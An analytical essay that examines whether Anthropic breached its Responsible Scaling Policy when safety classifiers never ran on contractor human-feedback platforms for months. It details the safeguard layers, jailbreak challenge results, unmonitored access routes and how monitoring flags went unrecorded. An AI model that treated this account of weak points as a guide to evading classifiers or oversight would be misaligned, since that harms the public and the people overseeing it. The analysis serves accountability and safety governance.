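The policy leaves little room for that reading, though. Section 3.3 treats a model as past a threshold unless Anthropic has shown that it is far enough below it. In a footnote there, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which a model is not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still can't rule out the risk. The glossary says ASL-3 is required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". ASL-2 is the baseline that covered all of Anthropic's earlier models.

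The remaining doubt is about timing, because Section 3.3 applies after Anthropic has finished its comprehensive tests, and it was still testing Opus 4 at launch. But under the policy, the tests and the decision should ideally take about a month. Unfinished tests are therefore a poor excuse for a nine-month gap, though they might excuse its first few weeks.

A breach also requires that contractors used a model that needed ASL-3, so conversations with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 would not count. The press accounts do not name the models, but tens of thousands of people spent nine months producing training data, so it is very likely that some of them used at least one of the company's leading models.

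Anthropic could also argue that the platforms were part of training, so the deployment standard did not apply to them. A footnote to section 6.2 gives this argument some support, because it makes ASL-3 security sufficient for continued training "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied". But the footnote concerns whether the company must pause pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not people's conversations with a model. Elsewhere, Anthropic defines deployment standards as measures for safe use by its own employees as well as by outsiders, so they surely cover use by contractors too.

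### The seven criteria

Section 4.1, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, committed Anthropic to evaluate whether its measures made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria, none of which mentions classifiers. It had removed most of the technical detail from the standard in October 2024 so that it could change its methods as it learned more. The missing classifiers were therefore not a breach by themselves, and whether Anthropic complied depends on whether the platforms met the criteria without them.

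The table sets each criterion beside the measures that Anthropic listed for it in its May 2025 activation report.

| Criterion | What version 2.2 requires | Measures Anthropic listed in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A compelling case that Anthropic has mapped how an attacker could misuse the system | Consultations with experts |
| Defense in depth | A series of layers, each designed to catch what earlier ones miss | Classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
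| Red-teaming | Tests showing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from generally accessible systems | Tests during development and before release, bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Evidence that Anthropic will find and fix compromises promptly enough | Rapid response to jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Evidence, specified in advance, that would show acceptable risk, and a process of regular review | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
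| Trusted users | Criteria for giving someone reduced safeguards, and other controls that provide equivalent assurance | Access controls |
| Third-party environments | Documentation of how models meet the other criteria on a partner's systems | Consistent classifiers and uniform access controls, among others |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from Claude, none of which involves taking a job with a data vendor. Three involve universal jailbreaks, which the attacker finds in public, discovers alone or buys. Two involve stolen model weights. In the other two, the attacker exploits a trusted user's exemption or asks questions that seem harmless.

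That omission made sense as long as the classifiers ran for everyone outside the company, because a contractor would have faced the same obstacles as a customer. The weak point was the assumption that they did, which Anthropic had probably never tested, since even its first Risk Report overlooked the platforms. The detailed threat models are confidential and may include a malicious contractor. On the public evidence, Anthropic fell short here, mostly because it misunderstood its own systems, not because it misjudged attackers.

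The platforms more clearly failed on defense in depth. Two protections act during a conversation, Claude's refusals and the classifiers. The refusals were already part of ASL-2, and the classifiers were the main addition in ASL-3. Contractors who used Opus 4 therefore did so under protection close to ASL-2. Anthropic had explained in its safeguards report that this was inadequate because many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models of the time.

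The red-teaming criterion is harder to apply, and may not apply at all, because it covers only "generally accessible systems" and people could use the platforms only if a vendor took them on. If it does apply, Anthropic's test results don't show whether the platforms met it, because the tests covered systems with the classifiers on. In a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, built to block questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. A contractor had no classifiers to get past, only Claude's own refusals.

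The rapid remediation criterion covers "jailbreaks or other attack pathways", and a setting that lets tens of thousands of outsiders skip the classifiers seems to be an attack pathway. Training a new classifier took well under an hour, although testing and release took longer. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a weakness in the classifiers within one to ten days, but this gap was still open when version 2.2 ceased to be in force.

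The criterion might leave Anthropic some room, because a fix only has to come soon enough to prevent the system from "meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm". But it seems too generous to say that nobody's ability increased if no attacker was on the platforms. The criterion is about what an attacker could do, and Anthropic has conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor. Even if none ever did, Anthropic had not shown that it would find such a fault in time, and it took most of a year to find this one.

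Anthropic has its best case on paper for the monitoring criterion, which requires the company to specify its evidence and define a process for reviewing it. Anthropic did both, but the process didn't work on the platforms, where the classifiers' flags never reached a reviewer. The rule's purpose is to find out whether the safeguards work, so it would be a very literal reading to argue that Anthropic only had to define a process and that running it badly was a separate failure.

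The third-party criterion probably doesn't apply directly, because it seems to cover Anthropic's models running on another company's systems, such as a cloud provider's. The contractor platforms look more like the reverse, since other companies' workers were using infrastructure that Anthropic's own teams also used. Still, it would be odd if Anthropic had to guarantee its safeguards on a partner's systems but not on its own.

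### What Anthropic said about coverage in May 2025

The activation report did not indicate that a large group of outsiders would be using Opus 4 without classifiers. Anthropic called the classifiers "central to our ASL-3 deployment protections". For third-party environments, it listed classifiers "consistent across environments". The exceptions it described were the monitored exemptions for vetted organizations.

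A reader of Anthropic's statements about coverage would have concluded that the classifiers covered everyone outside the company who used Opus 4, except users it had vetted and exempted. This was wrong from the start for the contractors. Anthropic also warned that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect" and said it hoped to debug it quickly, which is a reason to treat the inaccurate statements as an honest mistake.

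Anthropic also promised checks that should have caught the mistake. It said it would keep an inventory of its deployed models across "surfaces", the routes by which people reach a model, and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response on each. It would also test whether safeguards performed consistently across its products. Before an existing model went onto a new surface, the Responsible Scaling Officer would consider the same factors.

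An inventory that included the human feedback platforms should have exposed the gap almost immediately, because the classifiers had never run there. Perhaps the inventory omitted the platforms, or perhaps it listed them and someone recorded the classifiers as present without sending a test question. A single harmful request from a contractor's account would have shown that the classifiers weren't running.

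The word "product" gives Anthropic a partial excuse. Anthropic sells access to Claude through its app and its API, while a human feedback platform is a tool for making training data, so the consistency tests and the check before launch may not have applied to it. The promise to keep an inventory is not limited to products. It covers "deployed models across different surfaces", so it would exclude the platforms only if they were not a deployment at all.

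These promises have some force under the policy itself, because version 2.2 required the Safeguards Report and Anthropic cited the section with these checks as its way of meeting the monitoring criterion. If Anthropic did not run the checks on the platforms, it failed to do what it had offered as proof of compliance.

Two of the policy's deadlines do not count against Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and correct a meaningful problem, starting only when Anthropic learned of it. The policy also required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, to confirm their "suitability and sound implementation". That review was due by May 2026, but version 3.0 of the policy replaced version 2.2 in February.

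### Were the contractors employees, customers or trusted users?

Version 2.2 has no category that clearly fits the contractors. It divides users into external ("our users and customers") and internal ("our employees"). The contractors worked for vendors, so they were not employees, and they were not customers, since Anthropic was paying for their work. Of the two groups, external is the better fit, because the contractors were outside the company and "our users" is vague enough to include them.

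Anthropic's systems had labeled their traffic as internal, but that label was the fault, so it is hardly evidence of their status under the policy.

The contractors' classification matters because the policy allowed weaker safeguards for some users. According to its October 2024 changelog, systems open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming. For "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would instead require both access controls and monitoring. If the contractors' access fell into one of these categories, the policy might have allowed it without blocking classifiers.

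The weaker rule could cover the red-teamers on the platforms, who were doing safety testing in the ordinary sense, but contractors who only compared answers were not doing such testing. Anthropic would have to treat everyone on the platforms as a trusted user to bring them all under that rule.

One could reasonably argue that the data vendor's staff needed no closer checks than the staff of an exempted research company. The exemptions described in May 2025 went to organizations, and such a company presumably has scientists whom Anthropic has never checked individually. The vendor is also an organization, and Anthropic had a contract with it.

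One reason is that the research company knows its scientists and has a specific need for the answers. By contrast, The Next Web reported that many of Anthropic's vendors screened their workers too poorly to stop even low-skilled attackers. Another reason is that Anthropic said it vetted exempt users itself, by hand. This was important because Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024 described vetting as a "compensating control", meaning that it makes up for adjusted safeguards, and weak vetting could not make up for much.

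Monitoring was worse because the classifiers' flags were not recorded, so reviewers had no automatic way to notice a dangerous conversation on the platforms. Anthropic did keep the transcripts, and log retention is one of the alternative controls version 2.2 suggests for trusted users, along with vetting, secure access, monitoring and incident response. But nobody was searching the transcripts for biological misuse during the gap, so they could not have led anyone to intervene.

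So the platforms fell short even of the weaker rule. They had some access control, since a person needed a vendor to take them on, but there is little sign of the monitoring that the rule also required. This is true even for the red-teamers, who had the best claim to an exemption because of their work. It may also be true for Anthropic's own staff on the same infrastructure, because the setting turned off the records for everyone who used it. The staff may have been monitored in other ways that the press accounts do not describe.

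The weaker rule, which appears in the changelog, is also easier to meet than the standard itself. The standard mentions only trusted users and requires Anthropic to "demonstrate that an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic could not demonstrate this for people it didn't know were exempt. Even if every vendor had happened to screen its workers perfectly, Anthropic would not have followed the procedure.

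Anthropic could rely on a footnote in the policy. Where the text was unintentionally unclear, the company would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO and try to clarify it in the next update. The contractors' status was unclear, so either executive could have ruled that they counted as internal users. No published account mentions one doing so, and a ruling made after the gap was discovered would look like an excuse. Such a ruling would also not have solved the monitoring problem.

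### The case against a breach

Anthropic's best defense is that the standard governs the decision to deploy a model. In section 4.1, the company commits to "evaluate" its measures and make a "required showing". Under section 4.3, Anthropic may deploy the model if the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer determine that the measures are good enough. The glossary describes the Safeguards Report as covering the "planned implementation" of the safeguards and their expected effectiveness. Anthropic did the evaluation, wrote the report and, as far as anyone has shown, believed what was in it. On this view, the gap proves that the decision was based on a mistake, but the company still followed its policy.

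This defense is a fair reading of section 4, but it fits the rest of the policy badly. The opening commitment and section 6.1, which sets the conditions for deployment, are both about what Anthropic has "implemented". The yearly re-approval, which is supposed to confirm sound implementation, would be pointless if only the original decision counted. The defense would also reward carelessness, because a company that never tested its safeguards could keep believing in them indefinitely.

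Counting every fault as a breach would also be unreasonable, because a ten-minute outage would then break the policy and no company could comply for long. Anthropic argued similarly in May 2025 that the criteria on remediation and monitoring assume that defenses will sometimes have problems. A sensible reading would allow for faults that the company finds and fixes reasonably soon, but that allowance would be hard to extend to a safeguard that never worked on a system with tens of thousands of users.

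Anthropic can also rightly say that an unknown fault is very different from knowingly deploying a model without safeguards, but the difference matters mainly for how much blame the company deserves. A company can break a commitment without knowing it. Version 2.2 commits Anthropic to investigate "potential instances of noncompliance" and does not require that anybody knew about them at the time.

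Anthropic's past practice also suggests that the gap broke the policy. One of the minor lapses it reported in October 2024 concerned a change to its tests of autonomous ability. The policy was ambiguous about whether the text needed updating as well, but Anthropic listed the lapse anyway. If an ambiguous documentation issue counted as falling short, it is hard to see how nine months without the main ASL-3 safeguard could not.

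Mowshowitz similarly would like AI companies to honor the capability thresholds in their policies even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for" and people in a hurry to release a model will find rationalizations. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, because a policy that a company can set aside whenever it judges the risk to be low adds little to that judgment.

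A stronger argument that the gap did not break the policy rests on how Anthropic interpreted the standard in May 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that "robust" could reasonably mean several things and chose a fairly lenient meaning. It would identify the most obvious and likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way, but it did not think it had to block unlikely routes or stop every attempt. Joining a data vendor without knowing that its models are unfiltered is surely an unlikely route for an attacker, so the standard may never have required Anthropic to block it.

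The argument would be strong if the company had considered the contractors and reached this conclusion. But its judgments about which routes were unlikely depended on safeguards that the platforms lacked. For example, it considered abuse of a trusted user's exemption unlikely because it vetted those users, kept monitoring them and set security requirements for them.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if the classifiers were down and Claude answered harmful questions as a result, it would regard this as similar to a period when universal jailbreaks were available, "although worse". It expected such outages to be rare, and it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

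Version 2.2 was in force for 278 days after the launch of Opus 4. At Anthropic's expected rate, public jailbreaks would have been available on at most 28 to 56 of those days, while the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms for all 278. The comparison is rough, because anybody can search for a public jailbreak, but only contractors could use the platforms, and most of them presumably never noticed anything unusual. Claude may also have refused most of the harmful questions it got there. Even so, Anthropic had classed this kind of failure with the main danger that ASL-3 was meant to address.

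The safeguards that remained give Anthropic a weaker defense. It could point out that the standard requires several layers because any one of them may fail. But each layer is supposed to catch what the others miss, and without the classifiers or their records, little was left to catch what Claude itself failed to refuse.

If safeguards are not ready, section 6.2 of version 2.2 allows the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that are quicker or simpler to put in place, as long as they provide the same level of assurance. Anthropic suggests blocking some of the model's replies, switching to a less capable model for a particular subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. The two executives must share their plan with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model and replace it with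 one below the threshold.

Any of these would have been fairly easy on the contractor platforms. For instance, Anthropic could have sent biology questions to a weaker model and kept unfiltered access for a small group of red-teamers it had vetted itself. But the provision applies when the company knows a safeguard is missing and approves a substitute. There is no sign that anyone did so for the contractors, and by the time the classifiers began running on their platforms, version 2.2 was no longer in force.

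## Did it break the rewritten policy in force from February 2026?

It is harder to call the gap a breach of version 3, because the rewrite changed what Anthropic promised. The missing classifiers were contrary to a stated plan to maintain the ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic described those protections inaccurately in its February 2026 Risk Report. But the firmest duty in the new text is to report such lapses, and Anthropic reported this one in August.

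Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months into the gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it on 2 April, with the same wording in the passages that matter for the gap. The gap ended on an unknown day in April, when the classifiers began running on the contractor platforms. The two versions were therefore in force for the last five to nine weeks of the gap and, if traffic was steady, for roughly 15 to 25 million of the 133 million exchanges. Version 3.1 was in force for at most four of those weeks.

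### From a condition to a plan

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model past the CBRN-3 threshold only with the required safeguards or an adequate substitute in place. Version 3.0 has no such condition for biological weapons. Its core is a table of dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. For each ability, the table gives Anthropic's own plan for models that have it and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

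Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans "regardless of what any other company does". It also makes recommendations for the industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It sets further aims in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate public document on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company will openly grade itself on them, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

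The policy's language is firmest on reporting. Anthropic "will" publish regular Risk Reports covering its safeguards, its reasoning about the remaining risk and any noteworthy departures from the previous report. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment.

As a result, a lapse in safeguards no longer has a fixed consequence. If an engineer had discovered the gap on 23 February, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to find an interim measure or withdraw the affected models, but two days later that rule no longer applied. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in only two situations. Both involve models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and both depend on how far along or how careful its competitors are. In version 3.1, Anthropic added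 that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this does not bind it.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that a duty to report can handle faults of any size, while a strict condition needs an unwritten exception for small ones. But outsiders have little to hold the company to while a fault lasts, because they learn about it only afterward.

### The promise to "maintain or improve"

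Anthropic comes closest to promising something about classifiers in the table's row on known weapons, where it writes, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". These include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. The specifics may change, but Anthropic says its measures will stay at least as robust over time.

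On an ordinary reading, the gap conflicts with this. No blocking classifier ran on platforms that tens of thousands of outsiders used, and Anthropic had not exempted those people as trusted users.

In the passage, the words "ASL-3 protections" link to the May 2025 announcement, where Anthropic described classifiers that were consistent across environments, with exceptions for users it had vetted. A reader would naturally take that as the level Anthropic meant to maintain. A very literal reader could argue that the passage sets a standard for how good the classifiers must be, not where they must run, or that a company can maintain only what it has. By the second argument, Anthropic kept its protections at the same level until April and then improved them, because the contractor platforms had no classifiers in February.

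A more serious obstacle is that, according to a footnote, the column summarizes "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts" and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". The passage therefore binds Anthropic only as far as the commitment it summarizes does. No other section of version 3.0 mentions classifiers, so that commitment must come from an associated document.

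The promise could come from the Roadmap, but Anthropic declines to call the Roadmap's goals hard commitments. It could also come from the May 2025 safeguards report, but Anthropic wrote that report to show that it met a standard in version 2.2, which version 3.0 had just replaced. The Risk Reports also describe the classifiers, and version 3.0 requires Anthropic to either keep to those descriptions or report that it hasn't. A skeptic who traces the promise to its source may therefore find little more than a commitment to report when the classifiers lapse.

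That reading seems too weak. Anthropic uses the word "commitments" in the footnote, which is probably there to stop readers from counting the same promise twice. It also writes "we will maintain" about its protections, but only "we expect" about meeting the industry recommendation in the same row, which suggests that it chose the stronger wording deliberately.

The row contains one more hedge, that Anthropic cannot make guarantees "about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". This doesn't excuse the gap, because no attacker caused it and a company can promise to switch its classifiers on.

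The passage is probably best read as a firm public plan, weaker than the condition in version 2.2 but stronger than a Roadmap goal. Anthropic failed to carry out that plan on the contractor platforms. As under version 2.2, Anthropic's lack of knowledge bears more on how much blame it deserves than on whether it did what it said it would. Someone who thinks a company can break only a rule with a stated consequence would call this a missed plan rather than a broken rule, and the policy's text gives that view some support.

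Mowshowitz writes that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects companies to find a way around a threshold that catches something apparently harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that the threshold misses. If version 3 should be read that way, the footnote hardly matters, because the classifiers were meant to keep people Anthropic had not vetted from getting help with a biological weapon, and on these platforms they were doing nothing.

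### Is a contractor platform a "product surface"?

Anthropic also expects to continuously meet the industry recommendation for known weapons. The recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Anthropic wrote in the February Risk Report that it met this standard. The contractors on the feedback platforms had not stolen any weights, so the argument had to cover them only if they were using a "product surface", a term that Version 3.0 does not define.

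The wording mostly suggests that they were not, since Anthropic does not sell the platforms. Version 3.0 also mentions contractors only in the row on AI that can automate the work of large research teams. There, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders, partly by accounting for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". It suggests an internal usage policy and controls on "employees and contractors", including the CEO.

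So Anthropic distinguished internal tools from product surfaces and grouped contractors with insiders. It also recommended these precautions only for models more capable than any it believed it had in February. This implies a developer can make the recommended argument about known biological weapons without considering insiders.

However, the row on automated research is about insiders "with maximal levels of access", so Anthropic presumably meant contractors who work alongside its staff on sensitive systems. Most of the people on the human feedback platforms could only type questions to Claude and get answers, much as a customer can.

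Anthropic's earlier reason for excluding some insiders doesn't apply to these contractors either. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders in May 2025 because relatively few employees might be capable of it, and because the biological threat that worried the company involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". The platforms gave about 50,000 people access to models without their main safeguard, which is much closer to that threat than to the insider theft Anthropic excluded.

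The narrow reading probably fits the wording best, but it means the recommendation fails to cover anyone who reaches a model without using a product or stealing the weights. That includes the contractors on the feedback platforms and probably those who used an API key to reach Mythos Preview in April.

If the argument did not have to cover such people, Anthropic could meet the recommendation while 50,000 outsiders used its models without classifiers. If the argument did have to cover them, Anthropic was wrong to say in February that it met the standard, because it had not considered the platforms. Neither case would clearly be a breach, because Anthropic wrote only that it expected to follow this recommendation.

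A definition of "product surfaces" would settle whether the gap broke the policy. Anthropic has revised the policy three times since version 3.1, and at least the last two revisions came after the gap closed. Version 3.4 still doesn't define the term, and its passage on ASL-3 protections is unchanged.

### What the February Risk Report said about the classifiers

Describing a safeguard inaccurately is a different failure from letting it lapse, since Anthropic could have had the same gap and disclosed it. Accuracy matters more under version 3 than before because the policy now relies so heavily on Risk Reports.

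In the February report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among the safeguards on the models it kept under ASL-3, which then included Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The contractors may have been working with modified versions of these models instead of the ones on sale, but modified versions had the same ASL-3 status. The case is less clear if the contractors had an early version of an unreleased model, because version 3.0 requires a Risk Report to cover internal models only if they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones.

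Anthropic also listed the groups it allowed to work without the classifiers. The table compares them with the contractors, whom the report left out.

| Group without classifiers | Size | Who checked the users | In the February report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anthropic | Yes |
| Users of Claude Gov on classified American networks | No fixed limit | The US government, through security clearances | Yes |
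| Other exempt users | A few hundred | Anthropic | Yes |
| Contractors on the human feedback platforms | About 50,000 over eleven months | Outside vendors | No |

The figure of a few hundred was the most misleading. Not all of the 50,000 contractors would have been active in February, but if even 5% were, that would be 2,500 people, several times the number of "other exempt users".

The reason to count exemptions is to find out how many people can use the models without classifiers, and Anthropic's number was badly wrong for that purpose. Anthropic could correctly reply that it was counting exemptions, which are permissions it grants, and that it had never granted one to the contractors.

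The report's redactions are unlikely to explain the omission. Anthropic redacted one of the eight ways it listed for an attacker to get sustained help, and some details about exemptions. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic as later admitting that it had not considered the platforms in that report, so the redacted passages presumably did not cover them.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had tightened its rules for exemptions. In November 2025 it stopped exempting large organizations as a whole and began exempting only employees who could show a need. A scientist at a vetted company therefore had to justify access that a contractor at a data vendor got by default. Anthropic also began checking whether an organization's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm.

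Even the hackers in Anthropic's bounty program were under tighter control than the vendors' red-teamers. The hackers had to sign a confidentiality agreement, use designated accounts that Anthropic could monitor, and test only eight set questions about biology.

The report also said that Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems, to verify that the classifiers blocked the same content "across all surfaces". The tests must have missed the contractor platforms, or at least not carried the internal-use flag, because otherwise the first round would have exposed the gap. The description may well be accurate for the three environments it names, but a reader would have taken "all surfaces" to include more than those three.

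Anthropic was more forthcoming about another weakness. In its February report, it disclosed that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough to prioritize it, so the report was not simply an attempt to make the safeguards look complete. The disclosure also makes it easier to understand why the gap persisted, since offline monitoring was one of the layers that might have caught it. Version 3.0 does not list offline monitoring among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic will maintain, so scaling it back was not an obvious breach of that promise.

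It is less clear whether the inaccuracies themselves broke the policy. Version 3.0 does not explicitly require a Risk Report to be correct. Anthropic intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", but that is mostly a standard of honesty, and there is no sign that the company knew about the gap in February.

Other provisions are harder to satisfy with good intentions. Anthropic must document the safeguards on each model that a Risk Report covers and discuss how effective they are. It also says it will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. The February report discussed safeguards at length, so Anthropic met the first requirement in form. But Anthropic overlooked tens of thousands of outsiders who were using its models without the main safeguard, and a requirement to discuss effectiveness is of little use if Anthropic can meet it despite that oversight.

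The current text, version 3.4, is slightly stricter. Version 3.0 called for the safeguards Anthropic was "implementing", while in version 3.4 Anthropic promises to document those it has "implemented as of the coverage date". A company can be implementing a safeguard that has not yet reached every system, but it would find it harder to justify listing one as implemented if it had never run on a major platform.

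### The duty to report deviations

The rule most relevant to the gap applies after a Risk Report comes out. If the report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either act as described or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later Risk Report. It must also review any noteworthy deviations since the previous report, including temporary ones, and explain how they affected the overall level of risk.

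Because of the word "or" in this rule, Anthropic can comply by running the safeguard as described or by reporting that it didn't. A failed classifier therefore breaks the rule only if the company also doesn't report the failure.

The rule seems to assume that a Risk Report is accurate when published and that practices may change afterward. In this case, the description was wrong from the start. It makes more sense to test for a deviation by asking whether Anthropic's practices after February matched its description, and on the contractor platforms they did not. If only later changes counted as deviations, the rule would cover small changes to a working safeguard but not the discovery that the safeguard had never worked.

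Anthropic reported the gap's cause, size and effect on the February assessment in its August Risk Report. That seems to satisfy the rule. The policy required this disclosure, because a gap this large was surely noteworthy. Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot of information that it did not have to disclose, which may be true of other incidents in the report.

Anthropic presumably knew about the gap by the time it closed in April, and published its account on 14 August. That was within the six months the policy allows between Risk Reports, and the policy sets no shorter deadline for serious lapses. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, but that analysis covers the model's capabilities and propensities, so Anthropic could still wait until the next full report to disclose a fault in the safeguards.

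While the gap was open, anyone who knew about it had good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would have shown attackers where to look. That reason became much weaker once the classifiers were running. Earlier disclosure would also have let other AI developers check their own contractor platforms up to four months sooner.

The duty to "track" deviations is more awkward for Anthropic. If it means that the company must have a way to notice when its practices depart from a Risk Report, Anthropic failed in the weeks between February and April. If it means only that the company must record the departures it knows about, Anthropic probably complied. The narrower meaning fits the context better, because the word appears in a sentence about what to include in later reports. But it also makes the rule easy to satisfy, because a company that never checks its safeguards will know of few deviations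 to report.

Under the rule, Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk. This adds little, because the gap was not a change and Anthropic could not try to limit a fault it had not found.

Version 3.0 has separate rules for internal reporting. If a staff member reports possible noncompliance, Anthropic must investigate promptly and document its findings. It must tell the Board promptly if the report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, and it "may" also tell the public. The Next Web and Mowshowitz do not mention whether anyone filed such a report about the gap or when the Board learned of it. If an engineer found the incorrect flag and treated it as an ordinary bug, this process might never have started.

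The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now receive such information without a staff member alleging a breach. Since version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly on developments related to its Risk Reports, and version 3.4 lists safeguards among the subjects of those briefings.

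## How did Anthropic account for the gap?

Anthropic treated the gap as a mistake in assessing risk. It explained the fault, raised its risk rating for February and warned that it might have missed similar faults. But in the passages about the gap that outside readers have quoted from the August Risk Report, Anthropic did not say whether it had broken its own policy. It has also said little about what it did between closing the gap in April and disclosing it in August.

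### What Anthropic called it

Anthropic's central admission, quoted by The Next Web, was that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a part of the company's operations through which harm could come. Anthropic thus conceded that its analysis was incomplete. More awkwardly, its public description of the safeguards was also wrong.

The passages about the gap that The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz quote do not contain the words "noncompliance", "violation" or "deviation". They quote only a small part of the 186-page document, so any of these words could appear elsewhere in it. But at least one of them would probably have reported an admission of a breach, since The Next Web considered the gap the most serious matter in the document and Mowshowitz wrote several paragraphs about whether AI companies honor their own thresholds. None of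 the three reports a claim that Anthropic had complied, either.

The gap's place in the document also suggests that Anthropic saw it mainly as a question of risk. It appears in section 4.5.8.2.2, within the part on biological and chemical weapons, directly after the API key incident. Section 5.2 separately lists what Mowshowitz calls safety process failures. The cases he discusses from that list include the employee's unmonitored agents and the transcripts that Anthropic trained on by mistake, but not the gap. This arrangement helps readers judge how dangerous Claude is, since the gap bears directly on the biological rating, but it is less convenient for counting how often Anthropic's controls failed.

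Version 3 of the policy may have encouraged this approach. It requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from a Risk Report and explain how they affected the overall risk, but not to say whether a departure was a breach. A verdict would still have been useful. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets unclear passages of the policy and could have said in a sentence whether a contractor platform is a "product surface", which outsiders can only argue about.

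### The October 2024 admissions

Anthropic has discussed its own compliance more directly before. In the October 2024 entry of its public log, Anthropic listed cases in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements". There were four:

- A round of evaluations finished three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed. Anthropic said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months.
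- The company replaced the policy's placeholder test of autonomous ability with one it considered stronger, without updating the policy's ambiguous text. The new version removed the ambiguity.
- Some tests lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic began to track such omissions.
- Tests in one subject were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic said nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, and it added a note about this to the policy.

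In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy. Some of those changes were sensible, since a rushed evaluation is less useful than a slightly late one, but admitting a shortfall is fairly easy when the response is to change the rule. Anthropic was stricter about the classifier gap. It switched the classifiers on and left the policy's promise about ASL-3 protections unchanged, when it could have tried to write an exemption for contractors.

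In 2024, however, Anthropic compared its conduct with the text of its policy and reported even a three-day delay. By that standard, the gap belonged in the log too, especially since it was serious enough to change a company-wide rating.

The older policy made shortfalls easier to recognize, because a missed testing deadline is obvious. Version 3 consists largely of plans and reporting duties, and it is harder to tell when a company has fallen short of those. This explains only part of the difference, though, because version 2.2, with its firmer conditions, was in force for the first nine months of the gap.

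The log would have been a suitable place for a statement about the gap, because Anthropic uses it for more than changes to the policy's wording. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic recorded there its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In October 2024, seven months before the gap opened, one of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that it needed to track its compliance better.

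### The corrected rating

Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic revised its February rating to low. According to Mowshowitz, it also rated the biological risk in August as low. The risk therefore appears unchanged over the six months, whereas it would have appeared to rise without the revision.

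It is hard to say how large a change this was, because the ratings have no units. Anthropic says it considers the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. But Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he concludes that the choice is made partly by feel. Anthropic itself used the terms loosely when it summed up the February findings, calling the risks "low for each of our priority threat models" although it had rated three of the four "very low".

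Anthropic does give some numbers for novel weapons, a separate category whose risk it also rates low. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's estimates for a single well-resourced group: a 1 to 10 percent chance that it tries to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall figures he cites.

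The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low. The figures also seem to describe the likelihood of a catastrophe, not how much Claude adds to that likelihood. They therefore do little to define "low", but they show how much uncertainty the word can cover.

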